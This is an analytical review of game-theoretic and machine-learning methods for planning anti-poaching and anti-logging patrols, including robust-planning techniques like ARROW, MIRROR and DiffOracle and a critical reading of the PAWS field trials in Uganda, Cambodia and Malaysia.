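Finding the best patrol plan for every affordable team would take too long. The researchers' program, FORTIFY, starts by giving each team an optimistic score, using a simplified game that limits loggers to a few likely paths and overestimates what patrols can do. It then evaluates the team with the highest score more accurately, first with realistic patrols against the same few paths and then in the full game. The score usually drops, and the program moves on to whichever team now scores highest. It stops when a team evaluated in the full game has a score higher than every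 other team's optimistic score, because no other team can then be better.

FORTIFY solves the full game much as DeDOL does, by repeatedly adding each side's best reply to the other side's current mix of strategies until neither side can improve. But it calculates these replies instead of training neural networks to find them.

Raising the defender's budget from 10 to 40, enough for eight volunteers or five officers, reduced the expected loss in Madagascar from 266 points to 204. That is a drop of only 23%, which suggests that loggers still had plenty of poorly guarded routes. The calculation took about three minutes for the smallest budget and an hour for the largest. On artificial networks with six kinds of patroller, a randomly chosen team did up to almost 300% worse than the best one.

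Mc Carthy and colleagues did not report a field test, and the detection rates are expert guesses. The formula for shared stretches also assumes that patrollers fail independently. They list collusion with loggers as one reason patrols fail, but colluding officers are likely to fail together. Two officers who each miss 10% of loggers independently will together miss 1%. They will still miss 10% if a gang has paid the whole police post to let those loggers through.

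### Satellite images as patrol data

Satellite images cover both patrolled and unpatrolled forest, so they can provide a measure of forest loss that, unlike ranger records, doesn't depend on patrol effort.

In Brazil, officers use alerts from a satellite system called DETER to decide where to go, and impose penalties if they find illegal clearing. *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments* (2026) re-examines data from 2006 to 2016 to measure how fines affect later deforestation. Officers issue more fines where there is more clearing, just as rangers patrol more where they expect poaching, so the analysis relies on cloud cover. Clouds hide clearings from DETER and reduce enforcement for reasons unrelated to the people clearing the forest. The results suggest that fines still affect deforestation up to two years later.

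Ranger records rarely contain this kind of accidental variation in enforcement. It could still mislead if cloudy years are also rainy years, when clearing is harder. The data are yearly, so a patrol planner cannot use them to learn whether loggers react within weeks.

Satellites are much better at detecting cleared land than the loss of individual trees. Brazil's official yearly map records only cleared patches of at least 6.25 hectares. Chen and colleagues report that legal timber companies fell an average of one tree per acre, which would be about 15 trees in a patch that size, with the rest left standing. *Wall-to-Wall Amazon Forest Height Mapping* (2025) reports that illegal loggers often cut selectively too, and that no existing satellite data could detect the removal of single trees accurately over large areas. Its own map of tree heights suggests that such detection is feasible.

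Radar works through cloud. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a radar alert system and compares its alerts with field checks made in Malawi in October 2025. Its developers expect it to work for selective logging too, but the signal is weaker and they would have to retrain the system first. For now, a defender who relies on satellite alerts is likely to send patrols after people clearing land and miss those taking a few valuable trees.

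An alert also comes after the cutting has started. The World Wildlife Fund's Forest Foresight uses satellite images and other data to predict clearing months in advance, and rangers in Gabon, Suriname and Kalimantan have checked areas it marked as high-risk. Wageningen University & Research's *AI system predicts illegal deforestation* credits the system with preventing the clearing of 30 hectares near a gold mine. This case is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the miners later cleared forest elsewhere.

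Forest Foresight predicts where clearing will happen, whereas the forest games predict how loggers will respond to patrols. Johnson, Mc Carthy, Chen and their colleagues tested their games only on computers, although Mc Carthy's and Chen's groups used real maps. The DETER results suggest that people who clear forest do respond to enforcement, but nobody has used such data to check whether they stop at the depth a game predicts or switch to the road it predicts.

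## Planning when the attacker model may be wrong

A planner usually has to rely on an attacker model before anyone has checked how attackers respond to the plans it produces. How she should guard against errors depends on what might be wrong with the model. She may not know the payoffs, for example because nobody has counted the animals in half of the park. She may have the right kind of model with the wrong coefficients, such as a weight of −4 on coverage when the true one is −1. The model may have the wrong form, for example if it assumes that poachers know only how often rangers visit a cell when an informer is telling them today's route. It may also be out of date, for example because a new gang has moved in since last year.

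When planners don't know a payoff or coefficient, they can use a range instead of a single number and look for a plan that does reasonably well across that range. Guarding against an attacker model with the wrong form is harder, because someone has to think of the right form first.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose the defender has two plans and faces one of two types of attacker, but doesn't know which.

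| | Yield against type 1 | Yield against type 2 | Worst yield | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Plan Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under maximin, the defender chooses Q because it has the better worst case. Under minimax regret, she compares each plan with the best plan against each attacker type, and chooses the plan whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Against type 1, Q yields 5 and P yields 10, so Q's largest regret is 5. Against type 2, P yields 3 and Q yields 5, so P's largest regret is 2. She therefore chooses P.

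Maximin can be extremely cautious. It would still pick Q if P yielded 1,000 against type 1. Oddly, under minimax regret, adding a plan the defender won't use can change her choice. Suppose plan R yields 1 against type 1 and 9 against type 2. Adding R raises P's largest regret to 6, while Q's stays at 5 and R's is 9, so minimax regret switches from P to Q.

Neither rule uses probabilities. P does better than Q on average if the chance of facing type 1 is above two in seven. A planner with good evidence about that chance can choose the plan with the better average, as PAWS does with its population of poachers. The cautious rules are for planners who lack such evidence.

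The rules also give different answers in the earlier two-cell game, where the defender has always covered A two thirds of the time and so can't tell a strongly deterred poacher (weights of −4 on coverage and 0.5 on reward) from a weakly deterred one (−1 and 0.25).

| Coverage of A | Loss, strongly deterred | Loss, weakly deterred | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
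| 81.5% | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| 91.5% | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.55 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.33 |

Maximin gives 81.5%, the best plan against the strongly deterred poacher. Minimax regret gives about 91.5%, which is not the best plan against either poacher but is at most 0.12 worse than the best. If she could not rule out any way the poacher might choose between the cells, maximin would again give the 75% plan, which needs no model.

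### When nobody knows what a cell is worth

In 2015, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, in *Making the most of Our Regrets*, applied minimax regret to poachers who choose by SUQR in a park with uncertain payoffs. Their program, ARROW, gives each payoff a range and assumes that whatever the poacher gains, the defender loses. They illustrate it with two targets and one patrol:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
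|---|---|---|
| Poacher, not caught | 2 to 3 | 5 to 7 |
| Poacher, caught | −2 to 0 | −10 to −9 |

The poacher's weights are −10 on coverage, 2 on reward and 0.2 on penalty. ARROW's plan covers target 1 with probability 35% and target 2 with probability 65%. The plan's regret is largest when the poacher's true reward and penalty are 3 and 0 at target 1, and 5 and −10 at target 2. The poacher then attacks target 1 73% of the time, and the defender expects −0.14. If she had known the payoffs, she would have covered target 1 with probability 48%, sending most attacks to target 2 and earning 2.06. Her regret is the difference, 2.20. Every other plan has a larger regret for some payoffs within the ranges.

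Most of that regret comes from missed chances to catch the poacher at target 2, because his loss of 10 counts as the defender's gain of 10. Park managers who care more about live animals than arrests would want different payoffs. The researchers say their method can be extended to games where the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites.

ARROW can't check every combination of payoffs, so it alternates between two searches:

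- Find the plan with the smallest regret against a short list of possible payoffs.
- Search the full ranges for the payoffs that make this plan look worst, and add them to the list.

ARROW stops when the second search finds nothing worse than the cases already on the list. That search can miss the true worst case, but in tests ARROW did about as well with one starting point as with 20, as long as it repeated the two steps often enough.

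Nguyen and colleagues also wrote a version for parks with too little data to estimate any behavioural model. It assumes a perfectly rational poacher and solves games with 800 targets in under a minute. But in simulations with SUQR poachers, its plans had significantly more regret than ARROW's. Assuming perfect rationality is also a guess about the poacher's behaviour, so it is not necessarily the cautious choice.

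The researchers then compared ARROW with past patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park. On ten random sets of 50 cells, ARROW's plans had a much lower maximum regret than the rangers' patrols. This comparison favours ARROW because it was designed to minimise maximum regret, which the rangers were not trying to do. The researchers also chose the width of the animal-density ranges themselves, testing widths of 5 and 10.

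ARROW also depends on SUQR being roughly right. In the same study, SUQR with an added term for distance scored an AUC of 0.73 on attacks recorded in the park in 2012, compared with 0.67 without the term. That is far better than the roughly 0.57 SUQR scored in the CAPTURE tests. However, the researchers drew the training and test attacks at random from the same year, so they didn't test whether the model could forecast attacks in a later year.

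A park can also try to narrow the ranges, for example by sending a drone to count animals. ARROW identifies the cells that contribute most to the largest regret, which helps the park decide where to send the drone. In simulations on a five-by-five grid, flights planned this way reduced regret significantly more than flights along random paths. The simulations assumed that each flight halved the uncertainty in the cells it covered.

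### Playing against nature

MIRROR applies minimax regret to plans that last several months. Xu and colleagues assume that the chance of poachers attacking a cell depends on how attractive it is to them and on the previous month's patrols in and around it. The defender wants as many animals as possible to be alive at the end of the plan. She knows how strongly poachers react to patrols, but knows only a range for each cell's attractiveness.

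The researchers turn this into a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the attractiveness of every cell so as to maximise the defender's regret. MIRROR keeps a list of patrol policies and a list of possible parks, and repeats these steps up to ten times:

- Calculate the best mix of policies for the defender and the best mix of parks for nature.
- Train a new policy that does well against nature's mix, by trial and error in a simulator.
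- Train nature to find a park, together with a rival policy for that park, that makes the defender's mix look as bad as possible.
- Add the new policies and the new park to the lists.

Nature has the harder task, because changing the park changes both how well the defender's policies do and which policy would have been best. Training also doesn't always find the best policy. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one park sometimes did better in another park than the policy trained for that other park. They therefore also train policies for slightly altered parks and add those to the list.

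In a simulator based on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, MIRROR had a lower maximum regret than the other methods, including planning for the middle of every range, in every setting tested, with 25 to 100 cells. Its lead grew as the plans got longer. The standard ranges were up to 3 units wide on the logistic scale, so a cell's chance of attack might be 5% at the bottom of a range and 51% at the top.

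The results have two weak points. First, the researchers measured regret against the best policy on their lists, so the true regret is larger if none of those policies was close to the best possible one. Second, the simulated poachers reacted to patrols with a standard coefficient of −5, while estimates from the park's records ranged from −0.04 to −0.31. The scales of patrol effort may differ, but if real poachers react much less than the simulated ones, planning months ahead gains the defender less. The regret results don't account for this possibility because Nature could not change the strength of the reaction.

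### Penalising uncertain predictions

A simpler way to be cautious is to trust some predictions less than others. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu and colleagues use the variance that a Gaussian process attaches to each forecast, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then plan patrols to maximise the sum of these scores:

- score of a cell = predicted chance of a find × (1 − β × uncertainty)

β is also between 0 and 1. At 0 the planner ignores uncertainty, and at 1 the penalty is as strong as it can be.

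The paper reports that this increased the detection of snares by an average of 30%, a figure that comes from calculation rather than from field patrols. The researchers calculated one plan with the penalty and one without, then compared them on the score that includes the penalty. The cautious plan, which is the one with the penalty, maximises that score, so it must do at least as well as the other plan, apart from small approximation errors.

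For example, suppose a patrol can visit one of two cells. In the first, the predicted chance of a find is 20% and the uncertainty is 0.1. In the second, they are 25% and 0.5. With β = 1, the scores are 0.18 and 0.125, so the cautious planner picks the first cell and the ordinary planner picks the second. By the paper's measure, caution improves the result by 44%, even though the model predicts 20% fewer finds. The cautious plan may still be better in practice, if uncertain forecasts tend to be too high, but this comparison can't show it. (The field tests in the same paper checked the risk predictions, not these plans.)

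The comparison is more useful for deciding where to collect data. If the two plans score nearly the same, better forecasts would hardly change the patrols. A large gap means the plan depends heavily on places where the model's forecasts are uncertain.

As a side effect, the penalty sends patrols away from cells with few records, so those cells continue to have few records. In Murchison Falls, that would mean even fewer visits to the southeast of the park. Xu and colleagues point out that a planner could instead use the same uncertainty map to send rangers where the data are thinnest.

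### Risk that better data would not remove

Even a planner with a perfect model of poachers would not know where the elephants will be tomorrow. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* deals with this kind of uncertainty. Both sides know how likely each outcome is, but dislike gambling on it. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* mostly uses a measure called entropic utility:

- value of a gamble = −(1/θ) × ln(average of exp(−θ × payoff))

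θ measures how much a player dislikes risk. Take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. When θ is close to 0, it is worth its average of 0.5. When θ is 5, it is worth only 0.14.

A risk-averse poacher has a reason to spread his snares across targets, because elephants that avoid one place will probably turn up at another. In the standard game he gains nothing from spreading them, because his best target is at least as good as any mix. Spreading can also make the defender's problem less fragile. If the poacher has exactly one best mix of targets, and it changes smoothly with coverage, no plan depends on how he breaks a tie. The paper proves that both conditions hold under entropic utility if the targets he is choosing between differ enough in how their payoffs vary across outcomes.

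The paper tests the idea on elephant positions from Lobéké National Park, using games built with GUARD. More risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender responded by concentrating patrols on the places elephants visited most. Sinha calculated patrol plans from the earliest 70% of the positions and tested them on the rest. Accounting for risk aversion helped most when each patrol could cover only one target and the poacher was strongly risk-averse. When patrols could cover several targets on a trip, as ranger teams do, the gain was close to zero. Sinha assumed the levels of risk aversion because the data contain nothing about poachers.

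Entropic utility can also be interpreted as a way to plan when the model may be wrong. In this interpretation, an imaginary opponent changes the gamble's probabilities to lower its average payoff, but incurs a penalty that grows as he moves them further from the original ones. The value of the gamble is the lowest sum of average payoff and penalty that he can reach. At θ = 5, he raises the chance of getting 0 from 50% to 99%. A defender who dislikes risk therefore plans the same way as one who suspects that her probabilities are wrong.

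### DiffOracle

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies that idea to poaching forecasts. Its attacker model is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Given where rangers patrolled the month before, the network starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a map of poaching remains. Each run gives a different map, so many runs together show the range of poaching patterns that might occur next month.

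On records from Murchison Falls, the diffusion model had a mean squared error of 23.46, compared with 24.21 for a Gaussian process and 24.40 for linear regression. Its error was about 4% lower than that of linear regression, the simplest method. In the WildFlow tests, which used a different measure and corrected for missed snares, a diffusion model did worse than logistic regression. The main reason to use a diffusion model here is that it produces whole maps, in which poaching in different cells can rise and fall together.

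The planner, DiffOracle, assumes that the true probabilities of these maps are close to the model's, but not identical. It measures closeness by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probabilities and the model's. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that poachers spread their snares and a 20% chance that they put them all in one valley. Limiting the divergence to about 0.1 allows the true chance of the second map to be up to about 40%.

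Within this limit, nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the defender. The solution has a simple form:

- new weight of a map = model's probability × exp(−γ × defender's payoff on that map)

If the valley map leaves the defender 2 points worse off and γ is 0.5, nature raises that map's probability from 20% to about 40%. The defender then adds the best plan against nature's choice, and nature finds new probabilities that lower the payoff from the defender's current mix of plans. They repeat these steps until neither can improve by more than a small amount. DeDOL and FORTIFY search in the same way.

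The researchers tested DiffOracle on simulated data and on groups of 20 cells around the worst hotspots in Murchison Falls. Compared with plans that assumed the diffusion model was correct, it reduced average regret by 62% to 74% and the worst regret by 59% to 79%. Cautious plans don't usually improve the average this much, because caution normally makes results worse when the model is right. The improvement was probably this large partly because the model was often badly wrong, and partly because the rival method was weak. It gave equal weight to five plans, while DiffOracle calculated the best mix. When the researchers moved γ towards 0, which removes the caution but keeps the rest of the method, DiffOracle did much worse.

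The real-data test used only 31 examples and assumed that rangers' records matched what poachers did. Attackers in the model respond only to the previous month's patrols, so the defender's plan can't influence attacks in the month it covers. DiffOracle is therefore a robust solution to a search problem more than to a leader-follower game.

Its protection against a wrong model is also limited, because nature can only change the probabilities of maps that the model already generates. If the network never produces a map with snares along a new logging road, no value of γ will make the defender prepare for snares there.

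### Learning while patrolling

A defender can use some patrols to learn what she doesn't know about attackers, instead of guarding against all of it. Researchers call this a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while losing money on the others. Rangers who visit only known hotspots won't discover new ones, but while they explore elsewhere, snares stay in the known hotspots.

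A common rule adds a bonus to each cell's record, which shrinks as visits accumulate:

- score = average finds per visit + √(2 × ln(all visits) ÷ visits to this cell)

Suppose rangers have found something on 30 of 100 visits to a hotspot and on one of four visits to a remote cell. The rule scores the hotspot 0.60 and the remote cell 1.77, so it sends them to the remote cell. With the same records, the penalty on uncertain predictions would send them to the hotspot.

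If rangers kept making a find on a quarter of their visits to the remote cell, they would go there about 70 more times before returning to the hotspot. Murchison Falls has more than 4,600 cells, so no ranger force could explore it this way. A practical method must use what rangers find in one cell to improve forecasts for similar cells. In *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, Xu, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues designed LIZARD to balance finding poaching with collecting data. LIZARD treats attacks as random draws that do not depend on what poachers have learned about the patrols, so it fits cases where poachers react little or slowly.

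Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, study a game that allows much more change, in which the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes can vary from round to round without any pattern. They prove that regret, here the total shortfall compared with the best single plan in hindsight, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, even if the defender learns after each round exactly who attacked.

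Their benchmark suits parks better than the usual one because it accounts for how attackers would have responded to the alternative plan. But the guarantee is uninformative at first and tightens slowly. Suppose a defender gets full reports and faces a single attacker of known type who strikes one or two targets a month. For the first 12 months, the guaranteed limit on her average shortfall is no lower than the largest shortfall possible. After eight years, it is about a third of that. The method may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

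A second version needs only the number of attacks on each target. It picks a few plans whose results determine the results of all the others, so the defender learns something from every month's total about plans she has not tried. Chen and colleagues assume that she knows all the payoffs, that attackers respond perfectly to her current plan, and that she counts every attack, which is impossible if her patrols find only one snare in five.

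### Attackers who mislead the defender

A defender who learns from attacks gives attackers a reason to influence what she learns. Chen and colleagues show that if she always picks the plan that would have worked best so far, an opponent who can predict her choice can mislead her repeatedly, and her average shortfall may never shrink. They fix this by adding random noise to her records before she calculates each plan. She still follows the overall pattern in the records, but nobody can predict exactly what she will do next.

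In the theory of deceptive attackers, an attacker pretends to have different preferences. In the two-cell game, when the defender covers A two thirds of the time, both cells are worth the same to the poacher, so he loses nothing by going to B every month. If she concludes that he only wants B and moves the patrol there, he can go to A, meet no patrol and gain 6 instead of 0.67, while she loses 6. An efficient plan tends to leave attackers indifferent between several targets, so they can mislead the defender with little loss.

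The defender can decide in advance how she will respond to each pattern of attacks, choosing responses that make pretending unprofitable for the poacher. She can also limit how much recent data changes her plan. If she never lets the coverage of A fall below 60%, she loses at most 2.4 to a poacher who fools her completely. However, she also responds less when the poacher isn't pretending. If he really wanted only B, she would lose 1.2 a month by keeping the patrol in A that often, and nothing by guarding B every day.

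It isn't clear how much this kind of deception matters in parks. When dozens of people set snares independently, one of them can hardly change the records, and the others would get most of the benefit from any sacrifice he made to do so. A rhino-poaching gang with a contact among the rangers is more likely to try deception, but it has easier ways to avoid patrols.

### The price of caution and who sets it

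In the two-cell game, the 75% plan protects the defender against any poacher who knows only the coverage. It leaves her 0.06 worse off than the best plan would if the poacher is strongly deterred, and 0.50 worse off if he is weakly deterred. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on how likely she thinks the other possibilities are and how bad the worst outcome would be. A park with ten rhinos left has good reason to accept a larger loss than a park where antelope numbers recover within a few years.

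In the studies, researchers usually chose how much to guard against model error. They set the width of ARROW's payoff ranges, the width of MIRROR's attractiveness ranges and the levels of risk aversion in Lobéké. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, someone has to choose β. DiffOracle comes closest to basing the choice on data, by using the γ with the lowest average regret on 62 held-out examples. Performance fell when γ was too small, or so large that the worst case no longer resembled the forecast. But the 62 examples came from known hotspots under the old patrols, so they can't show how wrong the model is in the rest of the park or under a new plan.

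A possibility the planner leaves out of the set can matter more than how wide she makes the set. The 75% plan is supposed to limit her loss to 1.5, but she loses 3 on average if an informer tells the poacher each morning where the patrol is. In that case, she would lose only 2 by guarding A every day, which looked like the riskiest plan in the table.

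## What the field trials found

Between 2014 and 2019, researchers tested PAWS and its forecasting models with rangers in four protected areas: Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls in Uganda, Srepok in Cambodia, and a forest in Malaysia. The trials give fairly good evidence that rangers find more poaching where the models predict high risk than where they predict low risk. They give weak evidence that patrols planned with the models find more poaching than rangers would have found without them, and no evidence on whether fewer animals die.

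### Ranking places by risk

The longest trial took place in Queen Elizabeth National Park. Gholami and Ford (2017), in *Taking It for a Test Drive*, tested the model that combines decision trees with a Markov random field. After excluding places that rangers had patrolled unusually often or rarely, they listed 544 possible patrol areas, each nine square kilometres and within 5 km of a ranger post. They classed an area as high-risk if the model predicted attacks in at least five of its nine cells. Only 50 areas met this threshold. They chose 27 areas that did not overlap, five high-risk and 22 low-risk, and did not tell the rangers which were which.

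Between November 2016 and March 2017, rangers recorded these results:

| | High-risk areas | Low-risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of areas | 5 | 22 |
| Distance patrolled | 130 km | 322 km |
| Snare finds | 15 | 4 |
| Finds per km | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| Areas with any find | 2 | 3 |

The rate per kilometre was about nine times as high in the high-risk areas. Gholami and Ford say more than ten times, apparently because they divided rounded rates. The average for the whole park in the same months a year earlier was 0.04.

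Most of the difference between the high-risk and low-risk rates comes from one area. The five high-risk areas had an average of 3 finds and a standard deviation of 5.2, which is possible only if one area had 12 finds, another had 3 and the other three had none. Without the area that had 12, and assuming rangers walked equally far in all five, the high-risk rate drops to about 0.03 finds per kilometre, which is still more than twice the low-risk rate but below the park's average. A random choice of five of the park's 27 areas would include at least two of the five areas with finds about 22% of the time.

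Some accounts say this trial lasted five months, while others, including the survey by Perrault and colleagues, say eight. They differ because the first report covers only the months up to March, but rangers kept patrolling the same 27 areas until June 2017, according to Gholami's thesis. For all eight months, the thesis reports totals of 17 in the high-risk areas and 5 in the low-risk ones. These are probably counts of cells with finds, not individual finds, because the thesis gives a high-risk total of only 10 by the end of April, while the first report gives 15 by the end of March.

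The thesis reports a significant difference in each of three periods, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.003. The smallest comes from a single find, made in a high-risk area between November and January. Five of the 27 areas were high-risk, so this would happen by chance about one time in five. The chi-squared test Gholami used is unreliable with so few finds. It also treats neighbouring cells as independent, although one poacher may set snares in several of them. The later periods are more convincing, with 9 finds against 3 and then 7 against 2.

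Gholami also re-sorted the same areas using iWare-E, the later model that discounts blank records from short patrols, and 20 of the 22 finds fell in areas it rated high-risk. This is a useful check, but nobody had used those ratings to set up the trial.

The next two trials used three risk classes and concentrated on places that rangers had seldom patrolled, where a list of past finds would be of little help. In Murchison Falls, researchers chose blocks of four square kilometres and again hid the ratings from the rangers. Over five months, rangers found poaching in 38 cells.

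In Srepok, Xu and colleagues trained the Gaussian-process version of iWare-E on dry-season records. They divided the sanctuary into blocks of nine square kilometres and discarded the half that rangers had patrolled most. High-risk blocks came from the top fifth of predictions, medium-risk from the middle fifth and low-risk from the bottom fifth. The gaps between the classes make them easier to tell apart. The park manager wanted sites near roads and in the core protection zone, so the researchers picked five such blocks from each class. They gave rangers the coordinates of each block's centre, but not its risk class.

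| | Cells patrolled | Distance | Cells with finds | Share of cells | Per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017: high | 18 | 72 km | 6 | 33% | 8 |
| medium | 21 | 32 km | 5 | 24% | 16 |
| low | 10 | 13 km | 2 | 20% | 16 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018: high | 36 | 197 km | 17 | 47% | 9 |
| medium | 34 | 83 km | 7 | 21% | 8 |
| low | 13 | 45 km | 1 | 8% | 2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019: high | 42 | 104 km | 14 | 33% | 13 |
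| medium | 40 | 111 km | 5 | 13% | 4 |
| low | 36 | 84 km | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In Murchison Falls, the share of cells with finds was highest in high-risk cells and lowest in low-risk cells in both periods, and a chi-squared test on all the results gave a p-value of 0.01. But rangers searched the high-risk cells harder. In the first period, they walked about 4 km in each high-risk cell and less than 2 km in each of the others. Finds per kilometre were lowest in the high-risk cells.

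Xu and colleagues divide by cells because their model predicts whether a cell contains poaching, regardless of effort. Dividing by distance can be unfair in the opposite direction, since a cell counts only once however many snares rangers find there. A better check is to compare the results with what effort alone would have produced. If every cell had been equally likely to contain snares, the detection rate from the Cambodian experiment implies that the share of cells where rangers found poaching would have been more than twice as high in the high-risk group as in the medium-risk group. The actual shares were 33% and 24%, so the first period provides no evidence that the ranking worked.

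The second period is better evidence. Rangers walked further in each low-risk cell than in each medium-risk one, yet found poaching in only one of the 13 low-risk cells. Effort could still explain most of the difference between high and medium risk. Gholami argues that effort cannot explain all the results, because its correlation with finds was only 0.28. But a weak correlation across single cells does not prove this, because each cell's result depends heavily on luck.

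Srepok provides the strongest evidence for the forecasts, because rangers put similar effort into all three risk classes and the ranking holds both per cell and per kilometre patrolled. In a second round, in February and March 2019, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells. Per 100 km patrolled, they found poaching in about 10 high-risk cells and fewer than 3 medium-risk cells. Xu and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 and 0.007 for the two rounds.

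The data don't justify their conclusion that rangers can confidently spend less time in low-risk areas. If one low-risk cell in ten had contained a snare, rangers with the detection rate from the Cambodian experiment would still have had roughly a one-in-five chance of finding none in either round. The chance may have been higher, because rangers in Srepok usually travel by motorbike and may miss more snares.

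### Finding more than before

A good ranking helps only if it leads rangers to better places than they would have chosen anyway. The trials above did not test this, because they compared the model's high-risk areas with its low-risk areas. Three other results come closer to testing it, but each relies on a weak comparison.

The first comes from a one-month test of INTERCEPT, the set of five decision trees, in Queen Elizabeth National Park before the longer trial there. Kar and colleagues chose two areas of about nine square kilometres where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely patrolled. They compared the month's finds with the monthly average in and around those areas from 2003 to 2015:

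| | Test month | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Trespassing | 19 | 0.20 |
| Poaching of elephant, buffalo or hippo | 1 | 0.16 |
| Other poaching, including snares | 3 | 0.73 |
| Fishing | 1 | 0.73 |
| Plant harvesting | 1 | 0.46 |
| Total | 25 | 2.28 |

The total is 11 times the average, but 19 of the 25 finds were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding those, the month had six finds, compared with an average of about two. The six included an elephant carcass with its tusks removed, a roll of elephant snares, an active wire snare and a cache of ten antelope snares that had not yet been set.

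The average is a poor comparison because it does not account for how much rangers patrolled. Kar and colleagues deliberately chose areas that rangers seldom visited, so a month of regular patrols would probably have raised the count even if they had chosen the areas at random. Xu and colleagues later called the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

Historical averages can be misleading. At Murchison Falls, rangers had found snares in 10.4% of the cells they patrolled in a typical three-month period. During the trial, the rate was higher even in the cells the model rated low-risk, where rangers found poaching in 13%.

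The best-known figure from the trials comes from Srepok. In the first month, December 2018, 72 rangers in teams of eight removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. They also confiscated a firearm and saw three groups of poachers but did not catch them.

It is hard to know how many of these snares the forecast helped rangers find. Rangers detected poaching in 32 cells that month, but the results for the test blocks list only 19 cells with finds over two months, so at least 13 of the 32 were outside those blocks. The sanctuary had also more than doubled its number of rangers since 2016. Xu and colleagues do not compare December with earlier dry-season months, when rangers can reach more of the sanctuary.

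Only the Malaysian patrols followed routes from the redesigned PAWS planner. Fang and colleagues worked in Malaysia with two conservation groups, Panthera and Rimba, and report what the patrols found from November 2014 to August 2015. They kept the exact location secret to protect the animals and patrollers. Teams of three to seven people patrolled for four or five days at a time, walking about 9 km a day.

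| | All PAWS patrols | PAWS patrols on new ground | Earlier tiger survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 130 km | 20 km | 625 km |
| Human signs per km | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Animal signs per km | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

At 9 km a day, 130 km is about 14 days of walking, or three trips. Fang and colleagues say the comparison is not fair because the earlier patrols had a different purpose. The human signs also included a lighter and marks on trees, which show that people had been there but not necessarily that they were poaching.

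The PAWS patrols may have found more human signs because their routes tend to follow ridgelines, where people and large mammals both tend to walk. Such routes would probably turn up more signs of both even if the model of poachers were wrong, and animal signs rose more than human signs, by a factor of 2.3 compared with 1.5. The results from new ground are the most useful to a park, since rangers had no experience to rely on there, but they come from only 20 km of walking.

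None of these comparisons measures what a forecast adds to rangers' own knowledge. In Murchison Falls, rangers put more effort into the areas the model rated high-risk, although nobody had told them the ratings. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model agrees with experts, but it also means that rangers may often already know what the model predicts.

The finds in Srepok's first round suggest that the gain from patrolling only high-risk areas depends heavily on where rangers patrolled before. If they had divided their distance equally among the three risk classes, moving all of it to high-risk areas would have more than doubled their finds per kilometre. If they had already covered 80% of it in high-risk areas and the rest in medium-risk ones, the same move would have added only 15%. A trial could measure the real gain by having rangers choose half the patrol areas, using the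 model to choose the other half, and patrolling each half with equal effort.

### From snares to animals

None of the trials measured whether fewer animals died. Xu and colleagues write that each snare removed in Srepok represents one animal potentially saved. But many snares never catch anything, and poachers can soon replace the ones they lose because the wire is cheap. In the Nyungwe records from Rwanda, patrols cleared poaching from cells but had no visible effect on how often it returned.

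The number of finds is also an ambiguous measure of success, because it rises when rangers search in better places but also when there is more poaching. If patrols deterred poachers, rangers would eventually find fewer snares, and park managers who judged patrols by finds would think the patrols were getting worse.

To test whether PAWS saves animals, researchers would have to randomly assign parks, or large areas within them, to PAWS patrols or ordinary patrols, with the same number of rangers in each. The areas would have to be large because poachers who moved from a PAWS area to an ordinary one nearby would make PAWS look better than it was. Researchers would also have to count animals, or have separate teams search random plots for snares, over several years. This would be far more expensive than a few months of directed patrols.

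### Whether anyone tested the game

The trials in Queen Elizabeth, Murchison Falls and Srepok tested forecasts. Researchers told rangers which areas to search, and rangers decided how to search them. Nobody calculated a mixed strategy for these patrols, drew routes at random or measured whether poachers changed their behaviour in response. Xu and colleagues say that their field tests evaluate the predictive part of PAWS.

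In a related trial, Critchlow and colleagues (2017) used ranger data to redirect patrols, also without a game model. Kar and colleagues describe their forecasting model as similar to CAPTURE. Defenders can therefore use a forecast to direct patrols without a leader-follower game.

In Malaysia, rangers followed routes from a game-theoretic planner that combined a model of poachers, a method for handling uncertain payoffs and a detailed map of the terrain. Even a fair comparison with ordinary patrols could not have shown which of these helped. To measure what the game added, researchers would need to compare the planner's routes with routes built from the same map and forecast but without the game. Randomising also helps only once poachers have had time to look for a pattern, which they could hardly do in 14 days of patrols. Fang and colleagues expect its benefits to appear only in the long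 term.

The missing test matters for the advice to spend less time in Srepok's low-risk areas. That advice is sensible if poachers ignore patrols, but if they watch the patrols, an area that rangers stop visiting may not stay low-risk for long. A four-month trial that hides the ratings from everyone would not reveal this.

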